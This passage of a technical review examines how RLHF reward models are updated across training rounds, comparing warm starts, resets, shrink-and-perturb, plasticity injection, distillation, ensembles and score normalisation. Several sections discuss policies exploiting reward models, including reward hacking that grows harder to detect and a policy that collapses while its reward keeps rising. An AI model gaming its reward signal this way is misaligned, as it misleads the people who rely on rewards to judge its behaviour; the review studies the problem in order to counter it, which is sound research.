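| Scoring head updated at every step | 31.0% | 66.9% |
| R2M with its new module left untrained | 24.4% | 50.6% |
| R2M | 34.5% | 81.6% |

A reward model can therefore improve through continual updates without restarting. But the result is weak evidence about the plasticity of a whole network, because most of this network never changed. Updating only the original head helped in dialogue but hurt in summarisation, so the benefit of R2M seems to depend on the information added by the policy's activity. Replacing that activity with random noise lowered the dialogue win rate to 25.4 per cent.

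Labels generated this way are poorly suited to correcting an anchored reward model. In the earlier example of two answers scored 1.2 and 0.2, a human label favouring the lower-scoring answer pushes the scores towards each other with strength 0.73. A self-generated label favours the higher-scoring answer, so it pushes the scores further apart, with strength 0.27. If the model's ranking comes from misleading early labels, each of these self-generated updates reinforces the mistake, unless updates from other pairs outweigh it.

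### Self-generated labels can also damage a reward model

*The Flip Side of RLHF* (Wang, Wu and colleagues, 2026) updates the whole reward model, including the language model inside it. Each update starts from the previous step's weights, so this is a clearer case of incremental updating than R2M. The paper's method, SAVE, adds a second output that predicts the average score of the policy's answers to a given prompt. Training treats answers that score above this prediction as good and those below it as bad, and pushes the two groups' scores further apart.

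SAVE ignores answers too close to the prediction, using a threshold that loosens during training. It also drops a prompt if all the remaining answers fall on the same side of the prediction. The table gives average accuracy, in per cent, on six public tests of reward models. All versions start from the same three-billion-parameter reward model, and the columns show results with two policies.

| Version | Qwen2.5-3B policy | Qwen3-4B policy |
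|---|---|---|
| No further training | 76.0 | 76.0 |
| Continued training on fixed preference data | 76.4 | 76.4 |
| SAVE | 76.7 | 77.3 |
| SAVE with the policy frozen | 76.4 | 76.5 |
| Highest- against lowest-scoring answer | 76.0 | 76.1 |
| Average score of the group in place of the prediction | 69.0 | 68.6 |

The reward model's gains under SAVE were small, but it did not deteriorate, even though it was never reset to its original weights. Letting the policy change during training added 0.3 points with one policy and 0.8 with the other. This is some evidence that answers from a changing policy are more informative than answers from a fixed one, even when no person labels them.

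In the last row, accuracy fell by about seven points when Wang and colleagues used the group's average score to divide good answers from bad. SAVE also continued from the previous weights, and it improved, so a developer who saw only the first run might wrongly blame continual updating for the drop. The difference lay in how the two methods labelled the answers. An average always has some scores above it and some below, so it can force a division even among answers of equal quality. Training on those false distinctions would damage what the reward model had already learned.

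Labelling the highest-scoring answer the winner and the lowest-scoring one the loser, much as R2M does, brought almost no improvement. Wang and colleagues argue that this labelling trains the model to score equally good answers differently and to learn superficial features. In their test of R2M itself with the Qwen3-4B policy, the length-adjusted dialogue win rate rose only from 51.7 to 52.0 per cent, a much smaller gain than Huang and colleagues report for their own policies.

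In control tasks, McKinney and colleagues found that a reward model trained alongside one agent could fail when used to train a new one. SAVE's reward models passed a similar test. A new Qwen3-4B policy trained on the finished reward model reached a length-adjusted win rate of 54.2 per cent, against 53.3 per cent for the policy trained alongside it. But the new policy was already a competent chat model, so unlike McKinney and colleagues' new agents, it did not need guidance through a stage of very poor behaviour.

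R2M and SAVE both measured the reward model's accuracy on fixed public datasets. Anchoring would be easiest to see on human comparisons of the newest policy's answers, which neither paper used for testing. A reward model could become more accurate on the fixed datasets while still misjudging those answers. Neither paper compared the updated model with one trained afresh on the same pairs.

### When new data does not end exploitation

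Updating a reward model may also fail for reasons unrelated to its weights. The survey *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (2026) recommends updating the evaluator along with the policy, but warns that the two can settle into a new form of exploitation that is harder to detect. It also cites evidence that purely self-generated rewards often fail to produce a reliable evaluator, and concludes that human preference data are still necessary.

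*Mitigating Reward Hacking in Preference Reward Models with Evolving Penalties* (Baldo, Farinhas and colleagues, 2026) describes a method in which a language model periodically examines the policy's answers during training and writes penalties for undesirable habits that the reward model seems to encourage. A judge then applies those penalties to every answer. In clinical counselling and creative writing, training on the reward model alone kept raising the reward score but eventually lowered results on outside benchmarks. The penalties allowed longer training and led to better final results.

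Their method still helped after they retrained the reward model on the bad habits it had uncovered. If outdated labels had been the only problem, that retraining should have made penalties mostly unnecessary. A policy can apparently find new weaknesses in a reward model that has just learned about the old ones, so continued exploitation does not by itself show that the reward model failed to learn from the update.

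## Resets, distillation and other remedies applied to reward models

Most remedies for harmful starting weights and lost plasticity come from research on agents and image classifiers. The studies cited here provide clear evidence on reward models only for fresh starts and ensembles. PoLiCER, by Heo et al., also resets a reward model during training, but combines the reset with other changes.

| Remedy | Keeps | Discards | Treats | Tested on reward models |
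|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fresh start on all labels | Labels and any pretraining | All earlier preference training | Harmful starting weights, lost plasticity | Yes |
| Reset of the head or last layers | Labels and lower layers | The step from features to scores | Faults in the upper layers | Not separately |
| Reset of dormant units | All active units | Units that contribute almost nothing | Dormant units | No |
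| Shrink-and-perturb | A weakened copy of the old weights | Most of the model's confidence | Harmful starting weights, large weights | No |
| Penalty towards the initial weights | Whatever the labels still support | Changes that no label supports | Harmful starting weights, large weights | No |
| Plasticity injection | All current scores | Nothing | Lost plasticity in the upper layers | No |
| Distillation into a new network | The old model's scores | Its internal features | Features formed on early data | No |
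| Ensemble or weight average | What the members share | Part of what differs between them | Errors particular to one training run | Yes |

None of these remedies changes the labels or how much each one counts. In the earlier example of 400 early labels against 100 late ones, a model trained to the lowest loss would still rank the early winner first, whichever remedy was applied. Changing that ranking requires sample weights or new labels.

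### Fresh starts and partial resets

Restarting a reward model's training removes every fault that earlier preference training left in the weights, so it is the standard for judging remedies that need less compute, but the new model will still have errors. *Helping or Herding?* (2023) found that reward models with similar accuracy on familiar outputs can give very different rewards once a policy trains on them. A policy trained on one reward model did not improve when scored by another trained on the same data. A restart may therefore replace one set of errors on unfamiliar outputs with another.

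Nikishin and colleagues improved some agents by reinitialising only their last few layers and keeping the stored data. The equivalent for a reward model would be a new head on the body inherited from the previous round. (The usual fresh start for text puts a new head on the pretrained body instead.)

Resetting the head while the body stays frozen should change little, because with a small L2 penalty the new head would converge to the same weights as the old one, as explained earlier. A head reset can therefore matter only through the changes it causes in the layers below. These changes may do harm, because a random head sends arbitrary gradients into features that were already useful. *WARM* (Ramé, Vieillard and colleagues, 2024), a study of averaged reward models, avoids this by first fitting the head while the rest of the model stays frozen.

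Experiments on other networks also suggest that the last layer is the wrong place to intervene. When Ash and Adams applied their remedy, shrink-and-perturb, to only the last layer of an image classifier, the network did no better than with an ordinary warm start. Juliani and Ash changed their maze tasks between rounds by shuffling the pixels, replacing the mazes, or adding new mazes to the old ones. Resetting the agents' final layer did not fix plasticity loss in any of these cases. Deeper resets have done better in some settings, such as the frequently updated world models in *Mind the Model, Not the Agent*, where each reset reinitialized half of the hidden layers.

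A more selective method, ReDo, reinitialises only dormant units. Juliani and Ash checked for dormant units every 10 epochs and reset any with a dormancy score below 0.025. ReDo helped somewhat, but it did worse than an ordinary warm start when they added new mazes to the old ones, the condition most like a growing set of labels. As noted earlier, PEBBLE's leaky ReLU units never die completely, and activation scores are unreliable in language models.

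### Pulling weights back towards their starting point

Shrink-and-perturb is a compromise between a warm start and a fresh one. Before each round, the developer sets

θ_new = λθ_old + ε

where λ is a shrink factor between 0 and 1 and ε is a small amount of random noise. With λ = 1 and no noise, this is a warm start. With λ = 0, only random weights remain. In practice, Ash and Adams took the noise from a newly initialised network with its weights scaled down.

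In their experiment with successive batches of images, described earlier, a network with λ = 0.6 matched the accuracy of one trained from scratch and trained much faster. Some smaller values of λ gave higher accuracy than training from scratch and still took less time. The method also closed the warm-start gap in their film review classifier, which was their closest test to a text reward model.

Shrinking works partly by making the network less confident. In a ReLU network with L layers and no biases or normalisation, multiplying every weight by λ multiplies the output by λ^L. In a reward model of this kind, shrinking would preserve the ranking of items but bring their scores closer together. With four layers and λ = 0.6, a score gap of 4 becomes 0.52, and the model's confidence falls from 98 to 63 per cent. Before shrinking, a label that contradicts the model produces a gradient 55 times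 as large as one that agrees with it. Afterwards, the gradient is only 1.7 times as large. Old labels therefore influence the first updates of the new round, which they barely do after an ordinary warm start.

A text reward model needs a different version, since shrinking its weights towards zero would also weaken what it learned in pretraining. The developer could shrink only the change since the pretrained checkpoint:

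θ_new = θ_pre + λ(θ_old − θ_pre)

Wolf and colleagues initialised policies with nearly the same mixture, but no study cited here applies it to a reward model.

In *Deep Reinforcement Learning with Plasticity Injection*, neither shrink-and-perturb nor resets significantly improved agents that played Atari games for 200 million frames. The best setting for shrink-and-perturb did no shrinking. The paper suggests that the agents could not recover quickly because they stored only four million frames. This limit doesn't apply to a reward model that keeps all its labels.

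Noisy labels may make shrink-and-perturb more useful. Juliani and Ash cite work in which its advantage over ordinary regularisation depended on label noise. Preference labels contain a lot of noise. Ramé and colleagues note that InstructGPT's labellers agreed with one another only 72.6 per cent of the time.

Juliani and Ash also tried a "soft" version of shrinking, which multiplies the weights by 0.999999 after every gradient step and adds a millionth of a new random initialisation. If we ignore what training adds, about 90 per cent of an old weight remains after 100,000 steps. Of the regularisation methods they compared, it gave the best results on unseen tasks.

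Another continuous method, regenerative regularisation, adds a penalty to the loss:

α‖θ − θ₀‖²

Here θ₀ denotes the network's initial weights and α sets the strength of the penalty. The penalty reduced plasticity loss in all three maze conditions. Combined with layer normalisation, it also prevented the decline on unseen mazes, which layer normalisation alone did not do reliably.

For a text reward model, θ₀ would be the pretrained checkpoint. An ordinary warm start keeps whatever the last round of training left in parameter directions that the labels don't determine, while this penalty gradually erases it. Early labels would still shape the model because they remain in the loss. But if α is too high, the penalty will also stop the model from fitting new labels.

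### Plasticity injection

Plasticity injection adds new trainable weights without changing any of the network's current outputs. The developer splits the network into lower layers, which produce features φ, and upper layers h, which turn them into an output. After the injection, the output is

h(φ) + h₁(φ) − h₂(φ)

The old upper layers h are frozen. The new parts h₁ and h₂ start as identical random networks, so their outputs cancel exactly at first. Only h₁ and the lower layers train from then on, and h₁ learns a correction to the old output.

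The main experiments used one injection, after 50 million frames, in Double DQN, a value-learning agent. Across 57 Atari games, the agent's aggregate score was 20 per cent higher than with resets, shrink-and-perturb or wider layers. Performance improved consistently in 12 games and slightly in 18, changed little in 24 and worsened in 3. In Phoenix, the final score doubled. In Assault, the score stayed at a plateau because the agent had never learned to shoot sideways, which the game requires from a certain score onwards. New weights can't make up for experience the agent hasn't had, and in a reward model they could not make up for missing preference labels.

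Applied to a reward model, this method would avoid a sudden change in the policy's rewards, but the old model's errors would stay in the frozen part, and h₁ would have to learn to cancel them. The earlier experiments with residual reward models, in which a learned correction overcame a misleading fixed reward, suggest that this is possible.

Injecting only the linear head of a text reward model would achieve nothing. If w, a and b are the weights of the three heads, then

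w·φ + a·φ − b·φ = (w + a − b)·φ

This is still one linear head, and the weights a receive the same gradient that w would have received. Training therefore continues as before, apart from the effects of the optimiser's running averages and any penalty on the weights. The injection has to include at least one hidden layer, as it did in the Atari experiments, which replaced the last two of five layers. Juliani and Ash injected only the final layers of their agents, and the results were worse than with an ordinary warm start in all three maze conditions. The linearity of the head could explain why the injection didn't help, but it doesn't explain why the results were worse.

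### Moving an agent into a new network

Distillation trains a new network, the student, to reproduce the outputs of an old one, the teacher, without copying its weights. This is useful if the teacher performs well on its training data but has features that generalise badly.

In *Transient Non-Stationarity and Generalisation in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, Igl, Farquhar and colleagues (2020) trained a ResNet on CIFAR-10 for 2,500 epochs but altered the data for the first 1,000, for example by starting with a small part of the dataset and gradually adding the rest. The final training accuracy barely fell, but accuracy on unseen images fell considerably, and the remaining 1,500 epochs on the full dataset did not restore it.

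A student network was then trained for 1,000 epochs on the damaged network's predicted classes for the training images, rather than the true labels. It reached the test accuracy of a network trained on the full dataset from the beginning.

Igl and colleagues attribute the damage to "legacy features", which a network keeps using because they are good enough. In a further test, they varied how useful the features from the first phase were for the full dataset. Features that supported only about 30 per cent accuracy did little lasting harm, while those that supported about 60 per cent led to a marked drop in final performance. The recovery from nearly useless features is also evidence that dead units were not the main cause.

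If this carries over to reward models, the most harmful early features are those that remain partly predictive. In the earlier example, answer length would be such a feature if it still predicted many judgements in later rounds.

ITER, a method for agents, periodically distils the current agent (the teacher) into a new network (the student), which then replaces it. The student learns to match the teacher's action probabilities and value estimates. It also trains on the ordinary reinforcement learning losses, while the weight on matching the teacher falls linearly to zero. ITER improved performance in randomly generated mazes and several video games. In one game, Climber, it helped on unseen levels but not on the training levels, as expected if the student had learned better features. Agents trained only to match the teacher did worse than those that also used the reinforcement learning losses.

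A more recent method, REFIT, distils a policy once, when an agent moves from training on a fixed dataset to collecting its own experience. Huang, Qing and colleagues (2026) found in *Policy Plasticity Matters in Offline-to-Online Reinforcement Learning* that longer training on the fixed dataset left performance almost unchanged but reduced the share of active units. Policies with fewer active units improved less afterwards. REFIT copies the old policy's behaviour into a new network while a random half of that network's units stay frozen at their initial values. It then unfreezes those units and continues training on new experience. The table shows the total score on six tasks, averaged over five runs.

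| Policy at the start of online training | Total score |
|---|---|
| Old policy | 362.0 |
| New random policy | 401.6 |
| New policy after distillation | 445.4 |
| New policy after distillation with half its units frozen | 471.7 |

Resetting and distilling account for most of the gain. The evidence for freezing units is weaker, because 10 of the 26 points it added came from one maze task, where the version without freezing had a standard deviation of 23.6. Across a larger set of 16 tasks, the full method raised the total score by 35 per cent with one base algorithm and 20 per cent with another.

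Huang and colleagues distil only the policy, because distilling the critic as well caused a pronounced drop at the start of online training. Like a critic, a reward model outputs a number that the policy's training depends on, so small errors in a distilled copy could affect the policy. But unlike a critic's errors, a reward model's don't feed back into its own training targets.

### What distilling a reward model would require

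A student trained only on an old reward model's scores would learn its mistakes too. Suppose the old model still has a score gap of 4 in favour of the early winner, although the 500 labels in the earlier example support a gap of only 1.39. A student that matched those scores perfectly would also have a gap of 4. It would have new weights and possibly better features, but would reward the policy in exactly the same way.

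The loss therefore has to include the stored labels. One suitable form, adapted from ITER, is

L(θ) = −(1/N) Σᵢ ln σ(r_θ(Aᵢ) − r_θ(Bᵢ)) + α(1/M) Σⱼ (r_θ(yⱼ) − r_old(yⱼ))²

Here σ(x) = 1/(1 + exp(−x)). The first term is the ordinary Bradley-Terry loss on N labelled pairs in which judges preferred Aᵢ to Bᵢ. The second compares the new and old models' scores on M outputs yⱼ, which need no labels. The developer would reduce α to zero during training. No study cited here has tested this proposed loss on a reward model.

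The example shows why α has to fall. Copying the old scores alone would give a prediction of 98 per cent for the early winner, while the labels support 80 per cent. If both terms cover the same kind of pair, the student's best prediction is 89 per cent at α = 0.1, 81 per cent at α = 0.01 and 80 per cent at α = 0.

The outputs yⱼ in the second term should come from earlier rounds. Igl and colleagues rely on the teacher being accurate on its training data, and an old reward model is least reliable on the newest policy's outputs. The student should learn about current behaviour from the new labels.

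Distillation may not be worth doing when the developer has all the old labels, because a newly initialised model can learn from them directly and the old model's scores add no further human judgements. The scores might still help a small control model by giving it a target for each of thousands of stored clips when judges have compared only a few hundred. If the developer has deleted the old labels, the old model's scores may be the only record of them, and it becomes much harder to distinguish the model's errors from what it learned correctly.

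### Ensembles and averaged weights

In *Reward Model Ensembles Help Mitigate Overoptimization* (2023), ensembles that combined their members' scores cautiously, for example by taking the lowest, usually produced better policies than a single reward model. With a suitable penalty on the policy's distance from its starting point, these ensembles eliminated overoptimisation as measured by a larger reward model standing in for human judges. In *Helping or Herding?*, ensembles also beat single models, but some kinds of exploitation survived because all the members made similar errors.

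A simple model of error shows why. Suppose each member's score for some output is wrong by b, an error that all members share, plus an independent error with variance v. The average of M members has an expected squared error of

b² + v/M

With b = 1 and v = 1, a single model has an error of 2, five models have an error of 1.2, and adding more models can't reduce the error below 1. Labels that all the members train on contribute to b. If every member fits the 400 early labels and 100 late ones, each has a gap of 1.39, and so does their average. Because the members also agree with one another, a rule that responds to disagreement would not be triggered.

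Ensemble members can also share errors because their weights have a common origin. In *Helping or Herding?*, ensembles with separately pretrained members generalised better than those whose members differed only in fine-tuning. Warm-starting every member from the same previous reward model would presumably make them even more alike, since they would all inherit the same early features.

WARM averages the weights of the reward models instead of their scores, so training the policy takes no more compute than it would with a single reward model. Ramé and colleagues fine-tune several reward models from the same pretrained language model, varying the order of the labels, the training settings and sometimes the starting checkpoint from fine-tuning. Averaging works because shared pretraining keeps the models' weights close enough that the weights between them also perform well. It fails for networks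 trained from random weights, even the same random weights, so WARM isn't suitable for the small reward models used in control tasks.

On a summarisation task, a policy trained on the average of six reward models won 79.4 per cent of comparisons against one trained on the best single model. The language model that had supplied the preference labels also judged these comparisons. Averaging ten models delayed overoptimisation further but did not raise the best performance.

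WARM is more useful against memorised noise than against a shared bias. When Ramé and colleagues reversed a quarter of the training labels, averaging weights reproduced fewer of the false labels than averaging scores did, and it was slightly more accurate on unfamiliar summaries. In their simplified analysis, a feature that each training run learns with probability p has a weight of p in an ensemble but p² in WARM. A detail learned in one run out of five therefore has a weight of 0.2 in an ensemble and 0.04 in WARM. A feature that every run learns, such as a shared bias, has full weight in both.

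If every reward model averaged in WARM learned a preference for length from early labels, Ramé and colleagues acknowledge that WARM would probably reproduce it. They also suggest that WARM could support preferences that change over time, but they did not test it over repeated rounds. Wolf and colleagues averaged reward models from successive rounds and found no clear benefit for their smallest models.

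### When a reset changes the scale of the rewards

Resetting a reward model causes a problem that resetting a classifier doesn't, because the rest of the training system has adapted to the old model's scores and the new model may use a different range. The Bradley-Terry loss leaves the average score undetermined, and it keeps widening the gap between two items' scores as long as the labels all favor the same item. A model trained for longer, or with a weaker penalty on its weights, can therefore have larger gaps without ranking anything differently.

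Suppose the old reward model scores answer A at 1 and answer B at 0, and its replacement scores them at 5 and 3, so both score A higher. Policy 0 writes each answer half the time, and the value network has learned to predict the old average score of 0.5. The penalty for moving away from policy 0 has strength β = 0.5.

| | Old reward model | New reward model |
|---|---|---|
| Score of A | 1 | 5 |
| Score of B | 0 | 3 |
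| A's score minus the expected 0.5 | +0.5 | +4.5 |
| B's score minus the expected 0.5 | −0.5 | +2.5 |
| Best probability of A, given the penalty | 88% | 98% |

Because the new model's average score is higher, the value network's predictions are initially too low. Policy training raises the probability of answers that score above those predictions, so it would at first reinforce B as well as A. This error fades as the value network learns the new average.

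The wider gap has a lasting effect. With a penalty of strength β, the best policy gives each answer a probability proportional to π₀(y|x) exp(r(x, y)/β). The odds of A over B are therefore exp(1/0.5), or about 7.4, under the old model and exp(2/0.5), or about 55, under the new one. Doubling every gap has the same effect as halving β, so the policy moves further from policy 0 even though the judges' preferences haven't changed. Wolf and colleagues, for example, restart the reward model every round but hold β at 0.0001, so the effective strength of their penalty can vary between rounds.

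The usual remedy is to normalise the scores, as Ibarz and colleagues did in their Atari experiments. To stay on the old scale, the developer scores one fixed set of outputs with both models and sets

r′ = μ_old + s_old(r_new − μ_new)/s_new

where μ is a model's mean score on that set and s is its standard deviation. If the set consists of A and B, the old mean and deviation are 0.5 and 0.5, and the new ones are 4 and 1. The adjusted scores are then 1 for A and 0 for B, as before.

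The set should contain outputs of varied quality and stay the same from one reset to the next. If the developer used the current policy's outputs instead, subtracting their mean would hide any improvement, and dividing by a small spread would magnify noise once the answers became similar. Matching the old spread can also undo a real correction. If new labels show that the old model was too confident across the whole set, it would be better to keep the new spread and adjust β.

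For language models, judges compare answers to the same prompt, so the loss leaves a separate offset undetermined for each prompt, and a single overall mean can't correct them all. Subtracting the average score of several answers to the same prompt removes these offsets. RLOO, the algorithm used in the R2M experiments, makes a similar comparison within each group of answers. Subtracting an average doesn't correct the size of the gaps between scores, so the developer still has to match the spread or retune β after a reset.

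## How to find the cause and choose an update schedule

A reward model may fail because its labels are misleading, which a reset can't repair, or because the network no longer learns from them, which reweighting the labels can't fix. To find out which, a developer can take a late round, train three reward models on the same labels, and test each one on held-out comparisons of the current policy's outputs. None of the studies cited here ran this full comparison.

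| Model | Starting weights | Weight of each label |
|---|---|---|
| A | Last round's reward model | Equal |
| B | The original starting point | Equal |
| C | The original starting point | Higher for recent labels |

Comparing A with B is the data swap described earlier, and a higher score for B suggests that the cause is the model weights A inherited. B and C differ only in how much each label counts, so a higher score for C suggests that the cause is how much the early labels count.

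As a made-up example, suppose A ranks 66 per cent of the held-out pairs correctly, B 71 per cent and C 74 per cent. The inherited weights then reduce accuracy by five percentage points, and the early labels reduce it by another three.

Disagreement among judges limits how well any model can score. If a judge picks the more popular answer in a pair with probability p, two judges agree with probability p² + (1 − p)², while the best possible model matches one judge with probability p. So if judges agree on a share q of all pairs, no model can score above (1 + √(2q − 1))/2. With 68 per cent agreement, the limit is 80 per cent. C would then be at most six points below the limit, perhaps because it has too few labels or too small a network.

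Training loss on the newest labels shows whether lost plasticity explains A's five-point deficit. If A gets stuck at a higher loss than B, lost plasticity is the cause. If both fit those labels equally well, the deficit is only a warm-start gap.

Text reward models are often trained for only one pass over their labels, so models A and B might not fit them closely. In that case, the developer can train copies of both on a new batch of labels until the loss stops falling. The copies need the same learning rate and a restarted optimiser, since a decayed learning rate would look like lost plasticity.

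### Controls

If two models disagree on about 20 per cent of 1,000 held-out pairs, the standard error of the difference in their scores is about 1.4 points. The five-point gap would be clear, and the three-point gap would be just over two standard errors. With 200 pairs, the standard error is 3.1 points, and neither gap would be convincing.

That calculation leaves out variation between training runs, so each model needs several random seeds. Every repeat of A has to start at round 1 and replay the stored labels, because runs that continue from the same saved weights share any damage in them. With ten equal rounds and one pass per round over all the labels collected so far, a repeat of A takes as much compute as 5.5 fits of B.

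Equal tuning matters at least as much. Malik, Pyatkin and colleagues (2025), in *RewardBench 2*, present a benchmark in which a reward model usually has to pick the one correct answer out of four. They also trained reward models from one language model on one set of preference data, changing the learning rate and the number of passes. The average scores were:

| Learning rate | One pass | Two passes | Three passes |
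|---|---|---|---|
| 0.000001 | 57.2 | 60.1 | 60.0 |
| 0.000003 | 60.0 | 63.5 | 61.9 |
| 0.00002 | 55.6 | 52.9 | 49.8 |

The spread of nearly 14 points is far larger than the hypothetical gap between A and B. A has already trained on the old labels several times, so its best settings may differ from B's, and a developer who tunes only B could create a false gap. Each model should get the same number of tuning trials, scored on labels outside the final test set. The table also suggests that extra passes do the most harm at a high learning rate.

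C needs its own control because unequal weights reduce the effective amount of data. Another model could use C's weights but assign them to labels at random. If C performs better than that model, the age of the labels matters. If C performs worse than B, the old labels may still be useful, or the weights may fall too steeply with age.

All three models should also rank held-out pairs from earlier rounds, on older prompts. Suppose B gets 77 per cent of the round 1 pairs right and C gets 71 per cent (invented figures again). C's three-point gain on new outputs comes with a six-point loss on old ones. That loss is serious if the policy restarts from policy 0 each round, because it will produce answers like the old ones again.

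The test is also biased against A, and more seeds won't remove the bias. The current policy was trained on the previous reward model, so that model overrates many of the policy's outputs. A inherits those errors. B has its own errors, but no policy has exploited them yet, so the test can make B look better than it would be in use. Training a policy on each reward model would check for this.

### Why accuracy is not enough

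A more accurate reward model doesn't always produce a better policy. Malik and colleagues used PPO, a standard reinforcement learning algorithm, to train policies on 17 reward models. The starting policy averaged 54.1 on nine tasks.

| Reward models | Benchmark score | Policy's average after training |
|---|---|---|
| Nine matched to the policy's model family and prompts | 49.8–68.7 | 59.5–60.7 |
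| Three trained on data with reversed labels | 6.1–42.0 | 38.0–56.4 |
| Two trained on different prompts | 65.6–66.7 | 57.0–58.5 |
| Three built on a different fine-tuned model | 69.4–72.9 | 54.5–56.4 |

Among the nine matched models, a 19-point gap in accuracy made almost no difference to the policy. The most accurate reward model overall barely improved the policy, apparently because it came from a different line of fine-tuned models. However, these figures come from the best checkpoint in each policy's training, which hides any later collapse. Longer training might have revealed differences between the matched reward models.

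A, B and C share a base model, so the worst mismatch in the table can't arise between them. But if the prompts changed from round to round, steep recency weights would move C's training data away from the older prompts, which may hurt a policy that still trains on those prompts.

Testing a reward model by having it pick the best of several answers takes less compute than reinforcement learning, but it is a poor substitute. Across 113 reward models, benchmark accuracy had a correlation of 0.87 with the quality of the answers the models picked from sets of 16. But the model that was best of the 17 at picking answers did worst in PPO among the mismatched models.

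Other recent work also finds a weak link between reward model accuracy and policy quality. In *When Errors Can Be Beneficial*, Shang, Strauss and colleagues (2026) trained four language models with each of 13 reward models, running each combination three times. They used another reward model as the ground truth. The rank correlation between accuracy and the policy's improvement in ground-truth reward stayed below 0.4 and was sometimes negative.

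Their explanation is that some reward model errors do no harm and a few help. In their simplified analysis, training raises an answer's logit (its log-probability before normalisation) at a rate equal to its probability times the difference between its score and the policy's average score. Suppose a common answer, with a probability of 30 per cent, should score 0.8, a rare one, at 1 per cent, should score 1, and everything else should score −1. The average is −0.44, so the common answer's logit rises about 26 times as fast as the rare one's. The policy can settle on the common answer and take a very long time to switch to the better one. A reward model that wrongly scored the common answer at −1 would avoid this delay.

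Shang and colleagues also tested a modified accuracy measure that doesn't count a wrong ranking as an error if the rejected answers all score below the policy's average. It usually predicted the policy's improvement better than plain accuracy did, but the correlations were still weak. A developer could compute it for A, B and C by sampling from the current policy.

Two reward models can also agree with the labels equally often for different reasons. *R-Align* (Lai, Huang and colleagues, 2026) compared two generative reward models, which write out their reasoning before choosing an answer. The models scored 87.9 and 88.5 on RewardBench 2. A policy trained on the first kept improving, but one trained on the second collapsed even as its reward rose steadily. An AI judge found faulty reasoning behind 20.1 per cent of the first model's correct choices and 36.7 per cent of the second's.

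An ordinary reward model gives no reasons for its scores, and both it and an anchored model could be right by accident, for example by favouring length when the longer answer happens to be better. Test pairs in which the shorter answer is better would expose this. Preference tests can also miss differences between models of different sizes. *Pre-Trained Policy Discriminators are General Reward Models* (2025) reports that its reward models with 1.8 and 7 billion parameters did about equally well on preference tests, but the larger one was notably better for training policies.

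Accuracy therefore helps to find the cause of a fault, but choosing a schedule requires training policies. The developer puts the rewards on a common scale and trains one policy on each reward model, from the same starting policy. Judges then compare the policies' answers at several distances from policy 0. With 500 comparisons, a win rate near 50 per cent has a standard error of about 2.2 percentage points.

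Each run should also start with a new value network. *Off-Policy Corrected Reward Modeling for Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* reports that resetting the value network and optimiser without changing the reward model raised the win rate only from 59.6 to 60.0 per cent, in a single run. The reset is therefore unlikely to explain a large difference between policies.

When a larger reward model is used in place of the judges, average scores can miss disagreement about the best answers. Wolf and colleagues therefore standardised the scores and compared their whole distribution. In every round, the gap between the trained reward model and the judge widened again once the policy had moved far from policy 0.

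### What fresh starts cost

The 200,000 labels used by Asghari and colleagues make 3,125 batches of 64. An incremental update processes each batch once. A fresh start on all labels every 400 batches processes 400, then 800, and so on up to 2,800, followed by a final fit on all 3,125:

400 × (1 + 2 + … + 7) + 3,125 = 14,325 batches

This is about 4.6 times as many. Restarting every 200 batches takes 27,125 batches, or about 8.7 times as many. Halving the interval nearly doubles the number of batches, which is why Asghari and colleagues call short intervals computationally onerous, even though they improve results.

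The total training time depends on whether the policy restarts too. Training a policy is slow because it generates answers one token at a time. With a one-billion-parameter model, the off-policy correction paper reports 42 minutes for fitting a reward model and 507 for training the policy. If those proportions held, multiplying only the reward-model time by 4.6 would lengthen the whole run by about 27 per cent, and multiplying it by 8.7 would lengthen it by about 59 per cent. Restarting the policy at every refit as well, as periodic RLHF does, would multiply nearly all of the run's nine hours.

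Frequent refits can also disrupt the policy. In *Off-Policy Corrected Reward Modeling for Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, refitting after every 10,000 policy samples worked much worse than refitting after every 100,000. The paper suggests that the new value network is inaccurate for a while after each change of reward model. This result may be consistent with the benefit of short intervals in periodic RLHF, which uses no value network and collects new labels before each refit, whereas the off-policy method kept refitting to the same labels.

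### Few labels, many passes

Early overfitting is most likely in the small reward models used for control tasks. A reasonable default is to restart from random weights after each labelling session and train on all the labels, which takes little computation with networks this small. This advice is mainly inferred from results on image classifiers, world models and the agents that Nikishin and colleagues reset.

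Making fewer passes over the labels may be enough, but this is also inferred from the world-model results. Experiments on reward models do support asking judges about recent behaviour, as Hu and colleagues did, and softening the labels when judges make few mistakes, as Bai and colleagues did.

If the agent reacts badly to a sudden change in its rewards, a developer who averages three reward networks could try restarting one per session, though this is untested. The other two would still supply two-thirds of the average.

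### Large rounds on a pretrained model

When each round adds thousands of labels, the best-supported choice is to train on all the old and new labels together. Wolf and colleagues' experiments and Anthropic's comparison of early and mixed labels both favour this. The evidence is divided on how many passes to make over the data. The InstructGPT developers found that several passes quickly caused overfitting, but of the 18 best reward models that Malik and colleagues list by base model and training data, eight were trained for two passes. One pass is the safer default, though a second is worth testing at a low learning rate.

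Starting each round from the pretrained checkpoint is common practice, but its advantage over a warm start is only inferred. It avoids repeated passes over old labels and takes modest extra compute if the policy doesn't also have to restart. The evidence for restarting is stronger when the policy switches to a different model family, because mismatched reward models did badly in PPO.

Recency weights should be added only after C clearly beats B, both on held-out labels and in a policy run. The most similar technique that has been tested, the importance weights in the off-policy method, accounted for little of that method's gain.

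### Continuous updates that use each label once

Asghari and colleagues' results support incremental updates for at least 3,125 batches, but they don't show whether retraining from scratch would have produced a better reward model by that point.

A developer could check whether a reset would help by training a second reward model from the original starting point on all the labels collected so far, without using it to train the policy. Doing this once at the end brings the total to 6,250 batches, less than half as many as restarting every 400 batches would take. If the second model ranks new held-out pairs no better than the running model, there is little reason to reset. If it is clearly better, it can replace the running model once the developer has matched their score scales and tested it in a short policy run.

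Incremental updates never reuse old labels, so forgetting is a more obvious danger than anchoring. If periodic checks show that accuracy on early pairs has fallen, the developer can add one old label for every three new ones, which increases processing by a third. Both the periodic checks and this ratio are inferences, and the right ratio will depend on how often the policy still produces the older kinds of answer.
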